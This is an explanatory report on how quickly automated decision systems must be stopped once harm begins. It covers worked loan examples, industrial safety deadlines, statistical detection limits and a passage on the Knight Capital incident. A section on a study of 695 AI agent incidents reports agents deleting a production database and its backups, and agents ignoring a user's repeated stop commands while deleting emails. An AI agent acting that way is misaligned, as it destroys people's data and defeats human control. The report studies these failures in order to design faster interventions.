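# Detection-to-intervention latency in automated decision systems: how fast a response must be for the speed of harm

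## The steps between a fault and a verified stop

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people, content or money. Lenders use these systems to score borrowers, employers to screen job applications, social media companies to rank and remove posts, and trading firms to buy and sell shares. A faulty system may keep issuing decisions without crashing, some of them wrong, until somebody notices and stops it. The total harm depends on how fast the harm builds up and how long people take to end it.

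Onset is the moment the faulty system begins to cause harm, which people usually work out only afterwards. Detection delay runs from onset to the first signal that a person or system could act on. Detection-to-intervention latency runs from that signal until the harmful action actually stops. The two add up to the exposure time, the whole period in which harm accumulates. The allowable delay is the longest exposure time that keeps total harm within a limit the organisation has set. Five steps follow onset: detection, assessment, decision, suspension and verification.

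### A loan rule that goes wrong at 09:00

A hypothetical lender uses software to screen online applications. One morning an engineer publishes a new version of the screening rule that misreads some applicants' monthly income as yearly income. From then on, the rule wrongly refuses 30 qualified people an hour.

| Time | What happens | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The new rule goes live and the wrongful refusals begin | Onset |
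| 11:30 | A monitor sends an alert: the approval rate has fallen below its usual range | Detection |
| 11:50–12:40 | A risk analyst opens the alert, reads a sample of refused files and finds that most should have passed | Assessment |
| 13:05 | The head of lending, back from a meeting, orders the rule off | Decision |
| 13:20 | An engineer disables the rule and staff take over new applications | Suspension |
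| 15:00 onwards | A second team checks that no wrongful refusals have gone out since 13:20, then reworks the morning's files | Verification |

The detection delay is 2 hours 30 minutes, during which the rule refuses 75 people who should have passed. The detection-to-intervention latency is 1 hour 50 minutes, and in that time the rule wrongly refuses another 55. Exposure time is therefore 4 hours 20 minutes, and the rule wrongly refuses 130 people in total.

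The boundary between detection delay and latency is less certain than the table suggests, because it depends on which event counts as the first usable signal. Suppose an applicant had phoned at 10:10 to say that her refusal letter gave her salary as a twelfth of the true figure, and the call handler had filed this as an ordinary complaint. If the call counts as the first usable signal, the detection delay shrinks to 1 hour 10 minutes and the latency grows to 3 hours 10 minutes, but exposure time stays at 4 hours 20 minutes. An organisation can therefore make either part look shorter by moving the boundary, without reducing exposure time.

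The measured detection delay also depends on when the clock starts. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes starting the "time to detect" clock when customers can first see the impact, even if the company's own monitoring missed it. A lender that started its clock at the alert would record a detection delay of zero, however late the alert came.

### Who does the work, and what slows it down

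Onset needs nobody's attention. Someone releases code or changes a setting, or a data supplier alters a field, and the harm begins.

Faults may be detected by monitors (programs that compare a measurement with a threshold), by staff, or by the people affected by the system's decisions. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Some of that gap exists because the products were new, with nearly half of the AI services still in development or preview. But in 14.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers studied closely, the model ran without error and produced invalid output, and users were often the ones who noticed. The lender's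 rule has the same kind of fault. It answers every application promptly, so a monitor that checks only for crashes and slow responses would miss the fault.

One of the Microsoft monitors opens an incident when the failure rate passes 4% over the past 60 minutes. A lower threshold or a shorter window would catch some faults sooner but would also produce more false alarms. False alarms already made up 11.0% of the AI incidents that monitors raised, and each one takes engineers away from real faults.

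During assessment, someone works out whether the signal is real, how serious it is and which team should handle it. At a software company this person is usually the on-call engineer; at a lender it might be a risk analyst. Sending the problem to the wrong team is a common cause of delay. Chen and colleagues found that 90.7% of incidents raised by monitors went to the right team at the first attempt, while 14.3% of those reported by people needed reassignment. Incidents with a written troubleshooting guide also ended sooner.

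An incident's severity label also affects how quickly engineers respond. *FixItFlow* (2026) reports that Microsoft's two most serious classes of incident go to on-call engineers immediately on detection. Chen and colleagues found that low-severity incidents lasted longest, because they often sat unresolved. This is worrying because a fault that harms a few people a day can be labelled low-severity for months.

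Assessment may well take up much of the latency. *Diviner* (2026), which describes a software agent that helps engineers trace infrastructure failures, reports a "detection-to-mitigation time" that covers investigation, coordination and the fix. Across the groups that adopted the agent, this time was about 52% shorter for incidents in which it assisted. This is an association, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from faster investigation.

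The decision belongs to whoever has authority to stop the system, such as a product owner, a head of lending or sometimes an automatic rule authorized in advance. Delays at this step come more from people than from machines. A manager may be in a meeting, or may hesitate because stopping costs money and the evidence is incomplete. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a human reviewer has real control only with good enough evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene and a way to change what happens next. The lender's analyst had the evidence by 12:40 but lacked the authority, which added 25 minutes to the delay. A provisional stop, made before the fault is confirmed and lifted if the alarm proves false, would have let her act earlier.

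Suspension, usually by an engineer or an automatic switch, stops the system or one of its functions from taking further effect. It is slow when the only available switch turns off far more than the faulty part, or when no fallback (an older version, a simple rule, human staff) is ready to take over. It can also be incomplete. If refusals already in the queue at 13:20 still went out at 14:00, the harm stopped at 14:00, even if the log shows an earlier time.

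Verification means checking that the harm has stopped, that the repair works and that past decisions have been put right. It is best done by people who did not make the repair. Evidence can be slow to arrive, and staff drift back to their ordinary work once the alert clears. Time spent on verification adds nothing to exposure if the stop held, but if the stop failed, exposure has continued and the organisation learns this through verification.

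### Reporting, diagnosing and compensating

People easily mistake three other activities around an incident for stopping it. One is reporting it to a regulator. Suppose the lender's compliance officer notifies the regulator at 12:00, and the rule wrongly refuses another 40 people before it is suspended. A law may set a deadline for the report, and the lender can meet that deadline while the rule is still running.

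Diagnosis can wait until after the stop. The lender's engineers might not find the income error until 16:40, more than three hours after they disabled the rule. Microsoft's engineers often work in this order. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. They resolved 15.2% by rollback, which means returning to an earlier version that worked and doesn't require understanding the bug. Acting before the cause is known is risky. If the error had been in the income data instead of the rule, restoring the old rule would have changed nothing, and the engineers would have learned this only through verification.

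Compensation comes later still. The lender can reopen the 130 applications and pay for losses, which reduces the lasting damage but doesn't shorten the exposure time. It may not restore much for the applicant whose house purchase fell through that afternoon.

### Fast decisions and many decisions

*Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) distinguishes the duration of a decision, how long one judgment takes, from frequency, how often judgments happen. Susser uses frequency mostly to describe repeated judgments of one person, as when credit bureaus constantly adjust a score they once updated about monthly. When a fault affects a whole customer base, a better measure of how fast harm spreads than either duration or frequency is throughput, the number of decisions a system makes per unit of time across all customers.

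The lender's rule wrongly refuses 130 applications whether it takes a twentieth of a second or ten seconds to decide each one, as long as the same number arrive. If twice as many arrive and the share of errors stays the same, it wrongly refuses 260.

Susser notes that when each decision takes less time, more decisions can be made, and that near-instant ones let software block a payment or a post before it goes through. A person then has no time to catch an error before the decision takes effect. He also argues that people struggle to understand or contest decisions that come too quickly and too often. If so, very fast systems may lose some of the complaints that would have been the first sign of a fault.

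### What an average response time hides

Companies often summarise their incident record as a mean time to recovery. The mean counts a ten-hour incident and a five-minute incident once each, although the longer one may have done more than a hundred times the harm.

*Meet Alice. Alice is impatient* (Brooker, 2026) gives an example in which half of all outages end within 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. If outage lengths follow a log-normal curve (most values bunched at the short end, with a long tail to the right), the mean is just over an hour. Customers experience longer outages on average, because a long outage catches more of them. Brooker gives about six hours as the recovery time they experience, but this is the average full length of the outage a customer lands in. His formula, E[X²] / 2E[X], where X is the length of an outage, gives the average wait remaining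 when the customer arrives, which is about three hours here.

The same curve shows that the longest tenth of outages account for about half of all outage time. If harm accrues at a steady rate, those outages cause about half of the harm, and if harm speeds up as a fault persists, they cause more.

Real incident durations have this lopsided shape. According to InfoQ's account of a report on the VOID, a collection of public software incident reports, 53% of incidents were resolved within two hours, with a tail of longer ones. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, used simulations to show that mean recovery times are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis". Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) goes further and argues that the mean will never become useful, because as an organisation fixes its familiar faults, the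 remaining ones are novel, so people must improvise and durations vary without any stable pattern. In *measuring incidents*, jabenninghoff disagrees, and thinks that abandoning such measurements is a mistake and that we should instead ask under what conditions duration indicates improvement.

The objection to using the mean seems right when the goal is to limit harm, but duration is still worth measuring. Slow incidents are the ones that exceed the limit, so the most useful data are the longest exposure times and the step at which each incident stalled.

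### Where the steps fail: 695 incidents with AI agents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied these failures across many organisations in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They examined how interactions broke down between people and AI agents, which are systems that take actions towards a goal a user has set. They began with 3,754 records in two public repositories, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. Searches by product name, by an "agentic" tag and by words in the title produced 979 candidates, or 950 without duplicates. The researchers then read the linked news reports and kept 695 cases, discarding 255 because no real agent was involved, no failure had occurred, or the harm arose outside the interaction.

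They derived 12 failure modes from these, and three of the modes match steps leading to a stop. They also coded autonomy as low where the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high where the agent proceeded on its own.

| Failure mode | Incidents (of 695) | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
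| The failure was visible, but there was no time to intervene | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand over to a human, and it did not work | 42 | 25 | 17 |

One incident can fall under several modes, so the rows do not add up to a total.

Lovable, an agent that builds websites, wrote an access check with its logic reversed, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw before anyone caught it. An agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, too fast for a person to assess what was happening or decide how to respond. A director at Meta noticed in time that an agent was emptying her inbox, but the stop commands she repeatedly sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

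These counts can't be turned into failure rates, because the repositories hold only publicly reported cases and don't record how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Wang and colleagues warn that the record may lean towards severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, and that failures caught inside organisations rarely reach it. The search also missed cases. A check of 280 records outside the candidate set found 23 that belonged in the study, which would imply roughly 230 among all 2,775 such records. The 152 undetected failures include only those that somebody eventually detected, because the rest never enter a repository. The high-autonomy incidents fall mostly in the later years of the 2016–2026 record, so the split by autonomy partly compares newer systems with older ones. The repositories also don't record how many actions separated the last human input from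 the harm, so nobody can work out from the 60 cases how much more time a person would have needed.

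## How the speed of harm sets the time allowed

Safety standards for cars and chemical plants contain a rule for deciding how fast a response must be. During design, engineers estimate how long the equipment can run with a fault before somebody may get hurt, then show that detecting and reacting to the fault takes less time than that.

### Deadlines in cars and chemical plants

For cars, the deadline is the fault tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines it as the minimum time between a fault occurring and a possible hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar et al., *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). Suppose a steering fault could carry a car out of its lane in 400 milliseconds. If the electronics take 150 milliseconds to detect the fault, they have less than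 250 milliseconds left to bring the car to a safe state.

*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) defines fault handling time as fault detection time plus fault reaction time, and this total must be shorter than the fault tolerant time interval. Detection time corresponds to detection delay, reaction time to detection-to-intervention latency, and handling time to exposure time. Spreading a function over many components lengthens the handling time. Moving it onto one central computer shortens the path but means a single failure can disable everything.

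In chemical plants and refineries, the limit is the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did nothing. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries, both use the term. According to *SIF Response Time Calculations* (Chokshi, 2026), both standards require a response within this time. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, adds in a note to its published definition that the response should be quick enough under worst-case conditions. Texas Instruments (2023), a chip maker, describes the interval used for cars as similar.

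To estimate the process safety time, Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, divide a margin by a speed:

process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) / rate of change

One of Akintoye and Harrow's cases is a gas compressor whose outlet normally runs at 62°C. The alarm sounds at 80°C and the design limit is 120°C, which leaves a margin of 40 degrees. If the temperature rose by 5 degrees a minute (an invented rate), the process safety time would be 8 minutes. Real processes seldom change at a constant rate, so they check each estimate against a simulation of the plant.

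Their equation measures time from the alarm, while the IEC definition measures it from the failure. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) also measures from when the automatic protection trips, because it may be unclear when the trouble began. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, treats process safety time as the time to reach the trip point plus the response time available after it. Counting both periods is the safer way to budget time for an automated decision system, because the harm starts before the alert.

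The end of the interval is uncertain too. Jones and colleagues note that car engineers can record exactly when a fault occurred but usually judge by eye when the danger began. They propose calculating a collision hazard score from 0 to 100, based on distance, relative speed, visibility and similar factors, and using a threshold score to mark the start of the hazardous event. Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman (2019) observe in *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* that ISO 26262 asks engineers to divide up the interval but gives very little guidance on how.

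Software engineers have adopted the car intervals. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applies them to anomalies in networks of connected devices. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) uses them to time the response to an attack, from the start of the attack until the system reaches a safe state. In its tests, starting replacement software, which is one part of the automatic reaction, took at most 1.71 seconds.

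### Using only half the time

A common rule of thumb is that an automatic safety function, such as a sensor that closes a valve, should respond within half of the process safety time. According to Dearden, the other half allows for wear. Valves stick and sensors foul, so a function that meets its deadline when new may miss it years later. If the response takes half the process safety time at first, it can double in length before anyone is in danger. Over ten years, that allows for growth of about 7% a year, compounded.

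He finds this figure "disconcertingly high" for a well-designed function and calls the 50% rule somewhat arbitrary. He proposes that engineers estimate how much each part is likely to slow, then set the margin to match. Electrical switches that hardly age could use more than half the allowed time, while a valve in a dirty pipe might need a larger reserve or more frequent tests.

Stopping an automated decision system can take longer as the system ages. The engineer who knew how to shut it off may leave, the instructions may refer to an old dashboard, or the number of alerts may grow faster than the team. An organisation that timed its response only at launch would not know how much margin remained between its response time and the time allowed.

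### When a person can count as protection

Operator response time is the time a person needs to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Akintoye and Harrow cite an EEMUA guideline that recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that serves as a safety measure. They tested the design of a plant that makes para-xylene, a chemical used in plastics, against three faults: a compressor running too hot, a column at too high a pressure, and a column running low on liquid. In all three, the process safety time fell well below the guideline's minimum, so none of the alarms could count as effective protection.

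Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, describe a more permissive test. An independent protection layer (IPL) is a safeguard that works even if the others fail, and a person's response to an alarm can qualify. They usually want the maximum time allowed for the response to be half the process safety time or less. It should also exceed 10 minutes if the operator must go out into the plant, or 5 minutes if the work can be done from the control room. The plant then adds up three estimates:

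detection time + decision time + time to carry out the response

If the sum exceeds the time allowed, the human response fails this test, and the plant must redesign the response, validate it another way or install something faster.

Detection can use up all the time allowed. If an operator would notice the problem only on a walk round the plant every four hours, Bridges and colleagues set the detection time at four hours or more. They usually allow 10 minutes for the decision, or 5 where the cue is clear and little diagnosis is needed. They base this on older data from nuclear control rooms, which suggest a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and 99% within 40. They give no credit for a response that requires the operator to diagnose a novel fault.

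This exclusion matters a great deal for decision software, where faults are often new. The lender's analyst spent 50 minutes reading refused files because she had no written guide for a rule that confused monthly with yearly income. A plant engineer applying this test wouldn't count her as protection. She could count if she had simpler instructions, such as switching to the old rule whenever the approval rate drops below a set level, because she wouldn't have to diagnose a new fault before stopping the faulty rule.

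Bridges and colleagues also report 98 drills at three companies, covering 12 alarm responses. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and nobody failed. But the person running the drill handed the operator a card describing the alarm, so the drills didn't test whether operators would notice the alarm themselves. Some responses had only five drills, and an operator who fails three times in ten would still pass all five about one time in six.

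AIChE's *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* reports that some practitioners give a human response no credit for reducing risk, while others assume it cuts the risk more than tenfold. It holds that a human response should never be the last line of defence. Bridges and colleagues stress that people are better than automatic trips at recognising false alarms and avoiding needless shutdowns. Haste weakens that advantage. In the human-error table they use, the estimated error rate is ten times as high when people have barely enough time to respond.

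### Deadlines for harm that accumulates

A faulty decision system may harm someone with its first decision and more people as it keeps running, whereas an industrial plant is usually safe until a tank overflows or a pipe bursts. The deadline for intervening therefore depends on how much harm the organisation will accept, and someone has to state that limit in advance. The formulas and worked figures below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

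Let B be the limit on total harm and r the harm added per unit of time. If r stays steady, the allowable delay is

T = B / r

The time allowed is the limit on harm divided by the rate of harm. This has the same form as Akintoye and Harrow's equation, with the limit in place of the temperature margin. If an organisation accepts at most 100 wrong rejections, it has 10 days to stop a system that makes 10 a day, and 6 minutes to stop one that makes 1,000 an hour.

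With the same limit, the lender's rule, which wrongly refuses 30 people an hour, has an allowable delay of 3 hours 20 minutes. The fault began at 09:00, so the deadline was 12:20. The analyst was still reading files then, and an engineer did not disable the rule until an hour later. If the lender had planned to use only half of the interval, its deadline would have been 10:40, about 50 minutes before the alert arrived, so faster work after the alert could not have met it.

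The rate r is the throughput multiplied by the additional share of wrong decisions. It should be calculated for a busy hour, to plan for the worst case. If applications double on the first morning of the month, the allowable delay halves.

Harm can also speed up, as when one wrong output becomes the input for several more. Suppose the rate starts at h and grows exponentially at g per unit of time. After time T the total harm is (h/g)(e^(gT) − 1). Setting this equal to B and solving for T gives

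T = (1/g) ln(1 + gB/h)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a fault that starts at 10 wrong decisions an hour and doubles every hour, so that g is about 0.69.

| Limit on total harm (B) | Allowable delay at a steady 10 an hour | Allowable delay if the rate doubles hourly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 hours | about 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 100 hours | about 6 hours |

At a steady rate, accepting ten times the harm allows ten times as long to respond, but with hourly doubling each tenfold increase adds only about three hours. Delay also does more harm when the rate is doubling. If people stop the fault after four hours instead of three, the total rises from about 100 wrong decisions to about 216.

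Security researchers faced an early example of such a deadline with computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The Code Red worm of 2001 infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. In the 2003 paper *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues treated reaction time as a design requirement and simulated the outbreak under different defences. They concluded that a defence would have to act automatically within minutes and cover nearly all paths through the internet. People could not repair machines that fast. Most owners took sixteen days to remove the weakness that Code Red exploited.

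The allowable delay also depended on how the defence worked. *Reaction times*, from the internet research group CAIDA, gives preliminary figures for a worm that probes ten addresses a second. To hold the worm to 10% of vulnerable machines after a day, a defence that blocks infected machines by address had to react within 25 minutes, while one that recognises the worm's content had 3 hours. Moore and colleagues explain that a list of infected machines needs an update for every new infection, but one description of the worm covers every copy. For decision systems, this favours a switch that disables the faulty rule everywhere over correcting customers' accounts one by one.

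Code Red doubled every 40 minutes and a later worm, Slammer, about every 8.5 seconds, according to lecture slides by Stefan Savage, who co-wrote *Internet Quarantine*. A tenfold higher limit would therefore allow a little over two hours more against Code Red and 28 seconds more against Slammer.

Exponential growth doesn't last, because a worm runs out of machines to infect and a faulty rule runs out of customers. The formula therefore suits the early stage, which is also when a stop does the most good. Some harm fades with time, so a late stop prevents less of it. For example, a post may get most of its views early. Luck also affects the early stage. In the Code Red simulations, the worm had infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours, but more than roughly 80% in the worst 5% of runs. Moore and colleagues designed for those bad runs, since a defence built for the average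 outbreak would fail regularly.

If the harm is a single irreversible event, such as deleting a database that has no other copy, a response that comes after the event prevents none of the harm. Detection, assessment, decision and suspension must all finish before it. Cutting the response time from ten minutes to one does not help if the deletion takes nine seconds, as it did in the incident with the coding agent in Cursor. Protection has to be in place beforehand, for example through a rule that holds every deletion until a person approves it.

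### How many decisions it takes to notice a fault

Part of the allowable delay is needed to gather evidence. Every decision system makes some mistakes, so a monitor has to distinguish a real rise in the error rate from a chance cluster of errors. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how soon a monitor can detect such a rise for a given rate of false alarms.

The standard method is the CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a tutorial, explains how it works. After each decision, the monitor compares how likely the result would be with the fault and without it, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score:

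new score = max(0, old score + ln(probability with the fault / probability without it))

The score cannot fall below zero, and the monitor sends an alert when the score reaches a threshold. The score tends to drift down until the fault begins, and then tends to climb.

Suppose a system normally gets 1% of decisions wrong and a fault raises this to 2%. A wrong decision is twice as likely with the fault, so it adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score. A correct decision is slightly less likely, so it subtracts about 0.01. One wrong decision outweighs about 68 correct ones. Under the fault, the score gains only 0.0039 per decision on average, because most decisions are still correct.

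The choice of threshold trades speed against false alarms, which statisticians measure by the average run length. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as the average number of observations before the test raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how good the trade-off can get. If γ is the average run length and D the average information each decision carries once the fault has begun, the delay in decisions is at least roughly

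ln γ / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the faulty pattern of results differs from the normal one. In the example, D is the score's average gain, 0.0039. Lorden also showed that CUSUM comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, calls this the first optimality result for the worst-case version of the problem.

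Lorden's delay is the average time to detect a fault that starts at the worst possible moment, following the results that most slow detection. Later researchers thought this too pessimistic and proposed milder measures. The choice of measure makes little difference for CUSUM, because its worst case is a fault that starts when the score is zero, and a healthy system's score is near zero much of the time.

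With one false alarm per million decisions, ln γ is 13.8. Dividing this by 0.0039 gives about 3,500 decisions. The next table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger fault, each with a test tuned to it. The results are approximate, and roughest for the largest fault.

| Error rate rises from 1% to | Decisions before the alert | Extra wrong decisions by then | Delay at 10 decisions a minute | Delay at 1,000 a second |
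|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | about 280,000 | about 280 | 20 days | 4.7 minutes |
| 2% | about 3,500 | about 35 | 6 hours | 3.5 seconds |
| 10% | about 96 | about 9 | 10 minutes | 0.1 seconds |

The smallest faults do the most harm before an alert, because evidence of them builds up most slowly. Throughput does not change the number of extra mistakes made before the alert. A fault that doubles the error rate produces about 35 extra mistakes by then, whether that takes six hours or a few seconds.

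After an alert, the harm done while a person assesses it depends on the system's throughput. Suppose the assessment takes 30 minutes. At 10 decisions a minute, the system makes 300 decisions in that time, including about 3 additional mistakes. At 1,000 a second, it makes 1.8 million decisions, including about 18,000 additional mistakes. If the limit is 100 additional mistakes, the slow system can run for nearly 17 hours, which leaves ample time for the alert and the assessment. The fast system reaches the limit in 10 seconds, and detection uses 3.5 of them. A person can't assess the alert in the remaining 6.5 seconds, so the stop has to be automatic. In the slow system, detection takes over 90% of the total response time, so an organisation that wants to reduce harm there should improve its monitoring first.

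At one false alarm per million decisions, the slow system would have a false alarm about every 69 days and the fast one about every 17 minutes, which no team would tolerate. The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length, so the fast system could cut its false alarms to one every 69 days and still detect the fault in about 5.8 seconds.

All of these figures assume that feedback on whether each decision was right is immediate. That may be nearly true of a trade at an absurd price, but it is false for a loan, because the lender never sees whether a wrongly refused applicant would have repaid. If feedback takes 30 days, the fast system makes about 2.6 billion decisions before the first useful evidence is available. If staff check only one decision in a hundred, the system must make about 350,000 decisions for the monitor to have 3,500 checked ones. A hiring tool may decide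 on so few people that discrimination takes months to detect.

The calculation also assumes that decisions are independent and that both error rates are known beforehand. In practice, detection can take much longer than the theoretical minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) examines how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model produces after it starts making things up before a monitor detects it. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gave a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. Including the misses raised the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

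Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detectors' scores, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the data. The invented passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even a successful alert would often come as the passage was ending. Lorden's limit is therefore more useful for ruling out impossible plans than for predicting a monitor's performance.

### Stopping before the fault is confirmed

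If confirmation takes longer than the allowable delay, a provisional stop is the only way to stay within the limit. The suspicion must be strong enough to justify that stop. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, H the harm expected while people confirm it, and C the loss from a needless stop, in the same units as H.

Waiting for confirmation costs H if the fault is real, or pH on average. Stopping at once costs C if the alarm is false, or (1 − p)C on average. The organisation should therefore stop when

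pH > (1 − p)C

which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

At the lender, 70 minutes passed between the alert and the analyst's conclusion, and in that time the rule wrongly refused 35 people. Suppose that handing the morning's applications to staff unnecessarily would do as much damage as five wrongful refusals. The lender should then have switched the rule off at 11:30 if it thought the chance that the alert was real was more than 5/(5 + 35), or one in eight. Switching it off then would have prevented 55 wrongful refusals.

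Faster harm lowers the threshold for stopping. The system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would make 18,000 additional mistakes during a 30-minute assessment. Even if a needless stop does as much harm as 1,000 mistakes, the organisation should stop the system at a probability of just over 5%. It should then accept many false stops for each real one, but C should include the loss of trust among staff, who may start to ignore the alert or disconnect the switch after living through false stops.

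The probability p depends on both the test and how often real faults occur. If real faults occur once in 10 million decisions and false alarms once in a million, ten alerts in eleven are false and p is only about 9%. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer raises p to about 91% but adds about 1,200 decisions of delay. At 1,000 decisions a second, the added delay is 1.2 seconds, so the change is clearly worth making. At 10 decisions a minute, it is two hours, and a second check by a person may be quicker.

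The hardest input to set is the weight of H relative to C. The lender bears most of the cost of a needless stop, and the applicants bear most of the harm from waiting. A lender that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high. It is better to agree on the figures before an incident, when nobody is under pressure from falling sales.

The rule is harder to justify where the suspension itself harms people. One safety goal in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) is that an automated car's driving function must not be deactivated falsely. Switching it off at speed could cause the crash that the stop was meant to prevent, so the design switches to a fallback that keeps steering while the car slows down. Blocking a suspected worm can do similar harm on a smaller scale, since Moore and colleagues note that a mistaken block cuts off healthy machines.

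In such cases the formula leaves something out. It charges for the stop only if the alarm is false, on the assumption that a faulty system would have to stop sooner or later anyway. But if people depend on the system hour by hour, stopping it earlier harms them even when the fault is real. Let s be the harm that suspension causes per hour and r the harm that the fault causes per hour. The organisation should now stop provisionally when

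p × r > s

How long confirmation takes doesn't affect which harm is larger, because both grow in proportion to that time. If s is larger than r, a full stop does more harm than the fault even when the fault is certain to be real.

An organisation with a good fallback can suspend an automated system on weaker evidence of a fault. For example, a welfare agency's software might approve 200 emergency grants an hour, and the agency might suspect that it is wrongly refusing another 10. Suspending the software would delay 200 people an hour. If the agency counts a wrongful refusal as 1 unit of harm and an hour's delay as one-fiftieth of that, suspension does 4 units of harm an hour and the fault, if real, does 10, so the agency should suspend only if it thinks a fault is at least 40% likely. If staff could process 150 of the 200 grants by hand without delay, suspension would do 1 unit of harm an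 hour, and the threshold would fall to 10%.

For a family without food money, an hour's delay may be far worse than that. If it is a tenth as bad as a refusal, suspending the whole system does 20 units of harm an hour, and the agency shouldn't do it. A narrower stop can still work. The engineers on the refinery project in PTQ's issue faced this problem with steam, since losing the supply could set off a cascade of safety shutdowns elsewhere on the site. They gave each station that reduces the steam's pressure its own high-temperature trip, so that an overheating station shuts down alone. The welfare agency could similarly let approvals go through and hold only the refusals until a person has read them.

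## Automated trading: Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that traded shares for customers and for itself, and handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software flooded the market with unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

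### One server out of eight

The fault was in SMARS, a program that received customers' orders (parent orders) and filled them by sending smaller child orders to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once a parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders if anything switched it on.

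In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new trading programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it, a yes-or-no marker on an order. They installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so. The flag still started Power Peg on that server, while the other seven now ran the new code in response to it.

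When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into millions of child orders. These produced over 4 million executions (completed trades), about 19,000 per customer order, in 154 stocks and for more than 397 million shares. An SEC press release (2013) reports more than 4 million orders, but the SEC's legal order gives 4 million as the number of executions and reports only "millions" of orders.

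Knight unintentionally ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other stocks, and would have to buy those shares back.

### Ninety-seven emails before the opening bell

The first evidence of the fault came an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had received other orders for pre-market trading, and at about 8:01 an internal system began responding to them with automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 the system had sent 97 of these emails to a group of Knight staff, roughly one every 55 seconds.

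Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them on arrival. Power Peg was supposed to be disabled, so someone skimming the inbox could have taken the message for good news. Only someone who knew the history of SMARS would have noticed the problem, which was that a function retired nine years earlier was still receiving orders.

The detection delay depends on whether the emails count as the first usable signal. If they do, the signal came 89 minutes before onset, and Knight took 2 hours 14 minutes from then to stop the system. The SEC called the emails a "potential opportunity" to fix the fault before the opening, which seems fair, since a technician could have prevented the whole loss by recopying the code at 9:00. Staff didn't use the emails after the opening either, although they were searching for the faulty program and its name was in the emails.

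### How Knight spent the 45 minutes

The SEC gives few clock times after 9:30, so any timeline of the 45 minutes is approximate. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, a newspaper report by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced from the days after the incident, supplies some of the missing detail. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes another press report, based on unnamed sources, about the exchange's calls to Knight.

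| Time | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server starts sending unintended orders | Onset |
| 9:30 to about 9:35 | Senior staff see large positions building up, and NYSE officials call Knight | Detection |
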